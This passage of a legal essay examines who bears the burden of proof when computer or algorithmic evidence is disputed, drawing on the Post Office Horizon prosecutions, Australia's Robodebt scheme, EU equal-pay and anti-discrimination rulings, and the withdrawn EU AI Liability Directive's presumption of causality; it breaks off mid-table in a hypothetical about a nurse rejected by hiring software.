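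Courts then returned to an older presumption about mechanical devices, which had let them assume, for example, that the traffic lights at a junction were working. According to the Ministry of Justice, the court presumes that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the other side shows that the software *may* not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. On paper, the accused therefore has to show little, and the presumption resembles the American rule that moves only the burden of production.

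The presumption suits traffic lights better than accounting software. A broken light usually stays broken, and passers-by notice, whereas a software bug can sit harmlessly for years and cause an error only when certain events coincide. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not respond properly and she pressed the key again. The Horizon computer would have passed any ordinary check that morning, but it recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be short of £24,000 that it had never received.

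### From a shortfall to a conviction

Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that each branch should hold. When staff counted less, the Post Office normally told the sub-postmaster to make up the shortfall. Some paid from their savings. Others could not pay and signed accounts that showed the branch as balanced, because otherwise they could not open for the next trading period. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting as well as theft. The Post Office investigated these cases and prosecuted most of them itself.

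At trial the Post Office had to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt, and the presumption that computers work did not lower that standard. But the case for theft usually began with the claim that money was missing, and the Post Office could support that claim with Horizon's figures without proving that Horizon worked. If the jury accepted that money was missing and heard no convincing explanation, it could infer that the person in charge had taken the money.

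The accused now had to produce some reason to doubt the software. A sub-postmaster could say that the figures made no sense, but the Post Office could answer that thousands of other branches used the same system without trouble. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, had better evidence in the Known Error Log, its engineers' database of faults. Sub-postmasters had no access to the log, and Horizon did not warn them when a fault affected their branch. A prosecutor must disclose material that could help the defence, but here the prosecutor also owned the system under suspicion, and defence lawyers could not request records of specific faults they did not know existed.

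Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, mounted a fuller defence than most. She pleaded not guilty to stealing about £74,000, and her lawyers found an expert, who raised possible faults in Horizon but lacked the records to show that any had occurred at her branch. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had been discussing a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about sixty branches. Notes of their meeting recorded a concern that publicity could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for later discrepancies.

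A computer's overall reliability is also weaker evidence in a prosecuted case than it seems. Suppose a network of 12,000 branches balances its accounts every week, and the software gets 99.99% of the 624,000 balances a year right. About 62 will be wrong. If half of these show money missing, 31 honest people a year face a shortfall they cannot explain. If another 31 people steal from their branches in the same year, half of all the unexplained shortfalls are false. The presumption would then be correct for 99.99% of all balances but only half of those that lead to an accusation, and a one-in-two chance of guilt falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

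A sub-postmaster could face the same difficulty in a civil court. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself. In 2007 the High Court treated the accounts he had signed as correct unless he could show they were wrong, and concluded that Horizon had been working properly. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. The law on signed accounts had shifted the burden of proof to him, without any need for a special rule about computers.

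### What the courts found

About 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In his December 2019 judgment on Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of the system, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its successor was somewhat better but still had a significant number of bugs, and he described only the latest version as far more robust. Under both earlier versions, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a shortfall in a branch's accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's transaction data without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

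Fraser could reach these findings because the claimants had finally obtained the Known Error Log, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. Each side's expert could then examine the faults one by one, and the judge could follow their disagreement. The Court of Appeal had wanted the master to use this method in *Stephens v Cannon*, and here it worked on a large and complicated computer system. But it was too expensive to repeat in an ordinary theft trial. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money defending its position.

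The Ministry of Justice says courts wrongly convicted "hundreds" of sub-postmasters. The commonly cited total is more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, around 700 of them in Post Office prosecutions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024. In *Hamilton*, the court said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove there had been none. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left people on benefits to disprove debts it claimed they owed.

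### How much the presumption contributed

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever cited the presumption in proceedings against a sub-postmaster. But the article also explains that critics think the presumption reversed the burden of proof, because if the court assumes that the computer worked, the defendant has to prove that it did not. A presumption can have this effect even if nobody cites it, because prosecutors do not bother to prove what the court will assume.

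In a 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice instead attributed the miscarriages to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024), an article in a law journal on digital evidence, likewise argues that proper disclosure would have prevented the injustices, and calls for stronger deterrents against concealing evidence that the defence may not suspect exists.

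This is a serious argument, and section 69 itself gives it some support. If a store detective could vouch for a till, a Fujitsu engineer could have vouched for Horizon, and one did so at Misra's trial. A jury that cannot assess the software may still believe a confident engineer, even if the law requires the prosecution to call him.

Still, disclosure and the burden of proof are hard to separate. A party that benefits from a presumption wins if the court hears nothing about the software, so it gains by not disclosing its error log. A party that must prove the software reliable has to present evidence, and its witness has to answer questions under oath. The press release is partly consistent with this, since it says that changing the presumption could leave defendants better equipped to question computer evidence and put more onus on the party supplying it. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister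 who later answered for the government in the Lords, went further, calling the presumption an "enormous obstacle" for defendants because it is extremely difficult to prove that a system is not working.

### Proposals for a new rule

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a two-stage approach in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, the changes made to it and how its operators manage faults. If this material left real doubt about the record, that party would then have to prove that the record was reliable. The first stage is a small burden for the owner of a well-run system, who should have these records anyway, and it gives the accused information they can use before anyone needs an expert.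 Hay and Spier's reasoning about who can produce evidence more cheaply clearly supports placing this duty on the party relying on the record. Recent EU legislation takes a related approach to civil claims by letting courts order companies to disclose technical evidence.

For some time, ministers resisted reviewing the presumption. In May 2022 James Cartlidge, then a justice minister, replied to a parliamentary question that there were "no plans to review the presumption" because it applied widely and could be rebutted (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). The Horizon cases had by then shown that people without access to the system could do little to rebut the presumption.

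The government changed its position in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence that ran until 15 April. The ministry asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, what made it hard to rebut, how other countries certify software and whether there were enough qualified experts. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software *generates*, including evidence from accounting systems like Horizon and programs that detect fraud or plagiarism. A Turnitin score would therefore be covered if it were used in a criminal court. The proposal excluded evidence that a device merely *captures or records*, such as text messages, emails, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of what investigators extracted from a phone.

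The distinction makes sense for text messages, where the dispute is usually about who sent them and what they meant. It works less well for breathalysers, which calculate a reading from a sensor's signal, and for phone reports, which depend on one program correctly interpreting another's files. A boundary based on how the evidence is used might work better. Baroness Levitt suggested something similar when she saw a "very different case" for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

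Few of the responses have attracted much public attention, but some respondents published their own. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study the use of AI in criminal justice, considered both section 69 and the presumption that followed it outdated. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), Stephen Mason, a lawyer who has argued for years that the presumption is unsound, commended detailed submissions by the digital evidence specialist Peter Sommer and by Alistair Kelman and James Christie. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, suggested a system of assurances about software, an idea that peers later pressed on the minister.

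### The fear of swamping the courts

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to restore section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that software flaws can be hidden, that a lone defendant cannot inspect a corporation's system, and that AI and deepfakes make it even more dangerous to presume that computers are right. The human rights organisation JUSTICE supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

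Baroness Levitt replied that the amendment was too broad. Criminal courts rely every day on text messages, medical records, printouts from the driver licensing agency and criminal records from the police computer. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, she said that requiring prosecutors to prove that each system worked could bring the courts to a standstill. Her objection is strong against section 69 as Parliament wrote it in 1984, because the section required proof even when nobody disputed the computer and the records were plainly sound.

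The objection is weaker against a rule that asks for proof only after a challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter in which the minister compared the rules in other countries. In France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory authentication process. He observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. His point is fair, but the comparison is only a rough guide because it does not show how thoroughly courts there apply these requirements or how often anyone disputes the software.

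Baroness Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower amendment, which Parallel Parliament prints in full. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to provide a reasonable opportunity for challenge. Routine printouts, such as the licensing agency's record of a defendant's address, would then pass without a hearing, since defendants seldom dispute them.

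The second situation could have let Horizon evidence through. Before 2019, a judge who heard that thousands of branches used the system without complaint might well have decided that a sub-postmaster had no reasonable ground for attacking it. Such a test is still needed, because without one a defendant could delay a trial by disputing every record in it. The test becomes much safer if the defence already has the error log when the judge applies it. In the part of the March debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked the minister how people can assert their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

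Neither amendment settles what happens if the software's owner discloses everything, both experts testify and the court still cannot tell whether the record is right. In principle, a court that is not reasonably satisfied under the March wording must exclude the contested record, and the prosecution may then lose the case. Under the present rule the prosecution should also fail, because the accused has raised a doubt and the prosecution has not removed it. The two rules differ mainly at an earlier stage, in how much the accused must find out without help before they can dispute the record.

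### Where reform stands

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. By March, ministers were under pressure from all sides of the House. Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear" and complained that the call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier, as Parallel Parliament reports. After meeting Baroness Levitt, Lord Arbuthnot believed she intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The ministry promised to summarise the responses to its call for evidence "in due course" but has apparently not yet published a summary.

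New procedural rules could help a good deal by requiring prosecutors to say early which software their case depends on, hand over its error history and explain why they think it reliable. In January 2026 the government separately committed to modernising criminal disclosure (UK Parliament, *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review*, 2026). But Lord Arbuthnot expected the presumption itself to survive, which he called an "absurdity". He also asked whether the civil rules would change. A reform limited to criminal trials would not help a civil defendant like Lee Castleton.

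Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which the Post Office supplied on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords that Capture also contained errors. The government has agreed to compensate people affected by it. There are fewer than 30 such cases, and the first conviction resting on Capture has gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office chose to oppose the appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

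## Reversed burdens in two directions: Robodebt and equal pay

Robodebt, a debt-collection scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, accused people of having been overpaid welfare benefits and left them to prove otherwise. Sub-postmasters had faced much the same demand over the shortfalls Horizon showed. European equality law also reverses the burden of proof, but puts it on the employer, who must prove there was no discrimination once a worker shows facts that suggest it.

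Both reversals rely on an average. Robodebt averaged a person's yearly income to infer what she had earned in a particular fortnight. The leading European equal pay case used the average pay of a group of women to infer something about the two who were suing. Neither inference is reliable on its own, so it matters a good deal who holds the records that could correct it.

### Twenty-six equal fortnights

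Australian benefits for people with little or no work depend on what they earn each fortnight, and recipients report that income every two weeks to the benefits agency, Centrelink. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, usually as one figure for the year. Robodebt divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period of employment and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink.

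Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. Her employer reports the correct total but wrongly lists her as employed for the whole year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the $26,000 becomes $1,000 a fortnight, even for the months when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the calculation produces a debt of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

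Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data on benefit recipients, found that almost none of those with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many recipients also received benefits for only part of a year, often because they had found or lost a job.

### What Deanna Amato would have needed

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), accepted by both sides' lawyers, traces one debt. Deanna Amato worked for a café in 2011–12 and became a full-time student. From April 2012 she received Austudy, an income support payment for students aged 25 or older. The tax office had a figure of $24,811 for her café income that year. In 2018 the department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. It substituted this average for the income she had reported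 each fortnight and concluded that she owed $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10.

To answer, she would have needed payslips, bank statements or a letter from the café for a few weeks of work done more than five years earlier. The department already had the reports she made in 2012 and had paid her based on them. But its instructions did not let compliance officers use a person's earlier reports to calculate the debt unless they could verify the reports in a conversation with that person. If she did not respond, the officer was to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough.

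She did not respond because the department wrote to an address she had left in 2014. Since she no longer received benefits, she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. One registered letter came back. An officer telephoned twice, left messages, and raised the debt on the second day. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87, and she learned why from her accountant the following January. When she rang, an officer found that the calculation began two weeks too early and cut the debt to $2,504.42, but did not change the averaging.

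Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department used its legal power to demand records from the café and her bank. The café answered in a week and the bank in two. According to those records, the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others. It waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

An adjudicator could therefore have resolved the dispute. Two letters settled it, and the department could have sent them before accusing her. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to recipients and asked employers for information. The new scheme saved money by dropping that work.

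### The case for asking recipients, and where it fails

Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when a person had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. This position is reasonable up to a point, because people generally know more about their own earnings than a benefits agency does. Hay and Spier gave the same reason for making taxpayers prove their case.

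The notices also uncovered real overpayments. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment approving a settlement for Robodebt's victims, Justice Murphy noted that about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class had debts that were not based on averaging. The department had mostly assessed these debts from payslips, bank statements and other information people supplied. Murphy thought this group's claims were weak. A letter asking a person to explain a mismatch can be a sensible way to collect evidence.

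The problem was what happened when a recipient did not answer. Recipients had already reported their income each fortnight, when the facts were fresh, and nobody had told them to keep proof. Several years later, the department could compel an employer or a bank to produce records, while a former recipient could only ask for them. The mismatch that triggered the process was also very weak evidence, because averaged income will differ from actual income for anyone with irregular work, whether or not they reported honestly.

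If the results of the government's own trial held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging, according to passages of the 2023 Royal Commission report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the scheme's first three financial years.

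### What the courts and the Royal Commission decided

Amato's lawyers centred their case on the burden of proof. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) calls this the "reverse onus of proof" argument: if the calculation is unreliable to begin with, a person's failure to respond cannot turn it into a debt. No judge ruled on that argument after a contested hearing, because two days before the court made its orders, the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful. The orders of 27 November 2019 state that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the alleged debt. The conclusion that she did was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019).

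Under the declarations in the 2021 class action, a debt was invalid if the department relied solely on tax data and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. The department could therefore still average the income of someone on a steady wage if it first had some evidence that the wage was steady.

According to the court, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept using averaging despite about 29 decisions, up to May 2017, in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected the method. Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have appealed to a court if it disagreed, but it neither appealed nor changed its practice. A tribunal that places the burden of proof correctly protects people who appeal, but it does little for those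 who pay because they have thrown away their payslips.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, criticised the reversal, referring to the "sheer unreasonableness of placing the onus on recipients" to establish earnings from as long as five years earlier. Holmes criticised the penalty even more strongly. To impose one, officials needed to conclude that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. That conclusion required correspondingly strong evidence, and an income average and an unanswered letter fell far short of it.

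Three of the commission's 57 recommendations concern the default outcome. The agency should not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. Parliament should bring back a six-year limit on suing for old debts, which would spare people from reconstructing events from long ago. The government should publish the rules used by decision-making software so that independent experts can examine them.

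The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom Holmes had referred, and found serious corrupt conduct by two. One had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. To make these findings, the commission had to be "reasonably satisfied" of the facts on the balance of probabilities, under a line of Australian cases in which more serious accusations call for stronger evidence. The commission was right to take this care, but the scheme had accused people of under-reporting their income without it.

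The 2021 settlement paid about $112 million. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) replaced it with one worth a further $475 million in compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS News (2026). Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

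### Danfoss and the pay system nobody could read

The European reversal grew out of a dispute at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss gave workers in the same grade the same basic pay and added individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service. A union sued on behalf of two women, using figures for 157 employees that showed men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. The union could not show what caused the gap, because no woman could find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work. *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), ICLR's summary of the law report, describes the supplements as resting on "criteria known only to employer".

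The Danish arbitration board hearing the case asked the European Court of Justice who had to prove what. In October 1989, in Case 109/88, the court ruled that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, in the Czech government's case-law database (Úřad vlády ČR), explains that an employee facing an opaque system can show only an average difference, and that requiring more would leave her without effective legal protection.

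The average still does not prove that either woman was underpaid because of her sex, since a 6.85% gap might come from differences in training that the job required. But the company already knew how it had awarded each supplement, while the two women had no way of finding out. The company had also created this obscurity itself. In Robodebt, the department had powers to obtain the records, but the burden fell on the person who lacked those powers.

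After shifting the burden of proof to the company, the court explained how the company could justify its pay criteria. If "mobility" meant adapting to different hours and places of work, it could disadvantage women with family duties, so the company would have to show that such adaptability mattered for the particular tasks. The same went for training. If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work and women still came out worse, the company could not justify using it, since the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally less good. Length of service needed no special justification, because experience usually improves performance. In *Cadman* (2006), as summarised by Lexploria, the court kept this general rule, except where a worker can raise serious doubts about whether longer service made any difference in the job.

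### The two-step test

EU legislation turned this approach into a general rule, for sex discrimination in 1997 and then for other grounds. Article 8 of Directive 2000/43, which forbids discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, is typical. Claimants must first establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination has occurred. The respondent must then prove that there was no discrimination. The rule does not apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

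At the first step, the claimant has to prove the facts in the ordinary way, but not that they amount to discrimination. At the second step, the employer bears the burden of persuasion, so offering an explanation isn't enough. In American federal law, since the Supreme Court's 1981 *Burdine* decision, an employer answering a similar presumption has only had to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, much as under Rule 301.

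The difference determines who loses when a tribunal cannot resolve a technical dispute. Suppose a warehouse company sets bonuses with software, and women in one grade average €1,800 a year against €2,100 for men. The company's statistician testifies that the gap disappears after adjusting for shift patterns. The claimant's statistician answers that this result depends on how the company coded part-time staff. If the tribunal cannot tell who is right, the claimant would lose in an American court, but the company would lose under the European rule because the claimant has shown a gap in a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

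Once the burden has moved to the employer, the claimant benefits if the tribunal gives up too early on confusing expert evidence. The UK Supreme Court guarded against this in *Hewage* (2012), saying that the burden rules have "nothing to offer" where a tribunal can make positive findings either way.

A Bulgarian case shows what the respondent must prove. The electricity company CHEZ put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, and at eye level elsewhere. The company said that residents tampered with the meters, but when the equality authority asked for evidence, CHEZ replied that this was common knowledge. In 2015 the European court listed the company's failure to provide evidence among the facts that could support a presumption of discrimination, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the presumption arose. If it did, CHEZ would have to prove that it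 had placed the meters there because of objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin.

### Employers who refuse to answer

A claimant needs some initial information to reach the second step. Equinet (2016), the network of European equality bodies, warns in its handbook on equal pay that complainants in many countries may not even know they earn less than their colleagues.

Galina Meister had this difficulty when she applied for a job as a software developer with a German company in 2006. She was 45, born in Russia, and held an engineering degree that the German authorities recognised. The company rejected her without an interview. It soon advertised a similar post and rejected her again when she applied. It would not say whom it had hired or on what criteria. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, but could not compare herself with the person hired.

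In Case C-415/10, decided in April 2012, the European court held that EU law gave the rejected applicant no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But a complete refusal to disclose information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. The court said the German court should weigh the refusal with the other facts, such as the company's acceptance that her skills matched the advertisement and its two decisions not to interview her. The German Federal Labour Court did so and dismissed her claim the following year.

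The ruling lets a court draw an inference from silence without requiring it to. The rule for pay is now stricter under the Pay Transparency Directive, 2023/970, which member states had to turn into national law by 7 June 2026. The Directive gives workers a right to learn the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers must also tell applicants the starting salary or range, and those with at least 100 workers must report their gender pay gaps. Article 18 repeats the two-step test and adds that an employer that has not met these transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has shown no facts that suggest discrimination. The only exception is where the employer proves that its breach was "manifestly unintentional and of a minor character".

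Under *Danfoss*, a worker had to show both an opaque pay system and a statistical pay gap to shift the burden of proof, but now opacity alone can be enough. An employer can avoid the reversal by publishing what the law requires, which usually costs little and gives workers the figures to judge whether they have a case.

### Do these rules invite weak claims?

Employers object that a reversed burden encourages people to bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement, because proving that something did not happen is difficult and expensive. The objection has force against any default that favours claimants, as the 300 extra appeals in the benefits example showed. Its strength here depends on how many claims fail at the first step, but there seem to be no good figures, because tribunal statistics usually record whether a claim succeeded and not the point at which it failed.

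The decided cases, including Meister's, suggest that the first step keeps out many claims. European Employment Law Cases (2012) reports a Danish dispute in which the burden did not shift even though age had played a small part. In the Royal Copenhagen porcelain case, *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, the European court refused in 1995 to treat a gap in average piece-rate earnings as sufficient by itself, because workers paid by the piece may produce different amounts. But the employer might bear the burden if nobody could identify what had determined the rates.

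British courts, applying a rule that came from EU law, have been just as strict. In *Madarassy* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment together show only that discrimination is possible. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied for more than 30 better jobs in the company and got none. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses any of the managers who had turned him down. The Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts that pointed to discrimination, and that the tribunal had been entitled to draw no conclusion from the managers' absence.

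After *Efobi*, the first step may be too hard for claimants, at least where only the employer knows who else applied. The new directive makes that step easier, so the objection about weak claims is stronger against Article 18 than against *Danfoss*. The directive also requires courts to be able to excuse a losing claimant from paying the employer's costs if she had reasonable grounds to sue. An employer that made a serious but innocent reporting mistake could face claims with little evidence behind them, though it would still win any that it could answer from its payroll records.

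### When software is the employer's reason

Few courts have yet applied the test to software that manages workers. The best-known decision came from a court in Bologna on 31 December 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo scored its riders on reliability and on their availability at busy times, and those with higher scores could book shifts earlier. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead lost points, whatever the reason. Unions argued that this penalised people who went on strike. The court accepted that the facts supported a presumption of discrimination, so Deliveroo had to rebut it. Because Deliveroo did not explain in any detail how the software calculated the scores, the court could find indirect discrimination without needing to understand the algorithm. It awarded the unions €50,000.

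A Dutch complaint about exam software ended differently. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam said that Proctorio, a program that monitors students during remote exams, had trouble detecting her face, and that she had to shine a lamp on it. She pointed to research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, held that this was enough to shift the burden and gave the university time to prove that the software had not discriminated against her. The university produced an analysis of the exam logs, and in October 2023 the Institute accepted that her skin colour had not caused the difficulties, though it criticised the university for handling her complaint carelessly. The student could not have obtained that evidence herself, and the university had not looked for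 it until the burden shifted.

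## The EU AI liability directive and its presumption of causality

The Amsterdam student could shift the burden onto her university because European law has a special rule for discrimination claims. A person whom an AI system harms in some other way usually has to sue for negligence and prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault, and that the fault caused the damage. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made causation easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, before Parliament had voted on it in plenary, and in autumn 2026 members of Parliament were arguing about whether to bring it back.

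The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) starts from a difference between AI and older technology. A careless driver who runs over a cyclist causes the injury directly, but when a company trains an AI system carelessly, the harm comes through the system's output. The victim can often see the output and the harm but not how the carelessness led to the output. The Commission thought that opaque and complex systems could make this link "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to prove.

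### How the presumption worked

Under Article 4(1), a court would have presumed the causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if three conditions held. First, the claimant had to show that the defendant was at fault for breaching a duty that directly serves to prevent this kind of damage. Second, it had to be "reasonably likely" in the circumstances that the fault had influenced the output. Third, the claimant had to show that the output had caused the damage. The same rule applied when the system failed to produce an output, as when a monitoring system raises no alarm.

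A breach would trigger the presumption only if a court could consider it reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did. The Commission did not think that failing to register a system with an authority could have such an influence. But a court could consider influence reasonably likely if a company ran a system outside its permitted area and an accident happened there.

The proposal does not define "reasonably likely", but it must be a weaker test than the ordinary standard of proof. If a court had to find influence more likely than not, it could treat the causal link as proved, and the presumption would add nothing. Suppose a court puts the chance that bad data influenced a decision at 40%. The claimant would lose on that point under the English civil standard. If 40% counts as reasonably likely, she would win it under the presumption unless the defendant disproved the link. Many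 continental courts require something closer to certainty to accept a fact, so the presumption could have helped claimants there even more.

To help claimants prove fault, Article 3 let a court order the provider of a high-risk AI system, or a business using one, to disclose evidence about it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines these systems and makes companies keep technical records on them, but gives injured people no right to see those records. A potential claimant had to ask the company for the evidence, be refused, and give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and could restrict who saw trade secrets.

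If a defendant disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, Article 3(5) required the court to presume that it had breached the relevant duty. The defendant could rebut this presumption too. Ignoring a request from the claimant did not trigger the presumption. The Pay Transparency Directive, by contrast, shifts the burden without a court order.

The rest of Article 4 narrowed the presumption of causality. Against the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4(2) recognised only five kinds of fault:

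- training data of poor quality;
- too little transparency;
- a design that prevented effective human oversight;
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity;
- failure to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system immediately.

Under Article 4(3), a business that used the system was at fault if it ignored the instructions, failed to monitor the system or fed it irrelevant data. Article 4(4) removed the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4(5) applied the presumption only where the court thought the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. Article 4(6) exempted most private users from it. Article 4(7) let the defendant rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

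The European Commission's updated text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), matched its wording to the final AI Act, which calls a business that uses an AI system its "deployer".

### A nurse and a screening program

Suppose a nurse who trained in Brazil applies to a hospital group in an EU country. The group screens applicants with a vendor's software, which rejects her after four minutes. The vendor trained the software on records of past hires, very few of whom had foreign diplomas. She suspects that it therefore gives such diplomas a low score, and she wants compensation from the vendor. (She might also have a discrimination claim against the hospitals.) Such recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act.

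A rejected job applicant must first show that the software, not a person, turned her down. The Commission excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human made the decision after assessing it, because a court can trace the damage to that human's act. An employer could exploit this exclusion by having a recruiter approve each batch of rejections. The parties would then dispute whether a recruiter who approved 300 rejections in an hour had assessed them.

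Next she asks the vendor how it chose and tested its training data. The vendor refuses, citing trade secrets. She shows the court her qualifications, the job advertisement and the time of the rejection, and the court orders disclosure. If she has already sued and the vendor disobeys, the court presumes that the data were inadequate. If the vendor complies, she receives several hundred pages and has to prove herself that the data were inadequate.

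The AI Act requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The claimant's expert testifies that foreign-trained nurses make up 0.3% of the records, too few for the system to learn anything about them. The vendor's expert replies that the system scores skills regardless of where people acquired them, so the data are representative in the way that matters. If the judge cannot tell who is right, the claimant has not proved fault, and the presumption of causality does not apply.

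If she gets past this point, influence on the rejection should be fairly easy to establish, because a shortage of foreign-trained nurses in the data could well affect how the system scores one. She must still prove that the rejection caused her a loss, and the proposal did not ease that burden. If the hospitals interviewed 20 people for two posts, her chance of getting one after an interview would have been about one in ten. If the job would have brought her an extra €30,000, a court in a country that compensates people for lost chances might award €3,000, which may not cover her expert's fee. She might get nothing elsewhere, because the Commission left it to national law to decide which losses count.

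The court would only now presume that the poor data caused the rejection. The vendor could try to block the presumption by arguing that she can prove the link herself now that she has its documents. It could also retrain the system on more balanced data, show that the new version still rejects her, and attribute the rejection to a missing certificate. Her expert might answer that the new version still learned from the same recruiters' past choices. If the judge cannot follow this argument, the vendor loses the point because it had to disprove the link.

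| Point in dispute | Who must persuade the court | If the court cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The software, not a recruiter, rejected her | Nurse | The directive does not apply |
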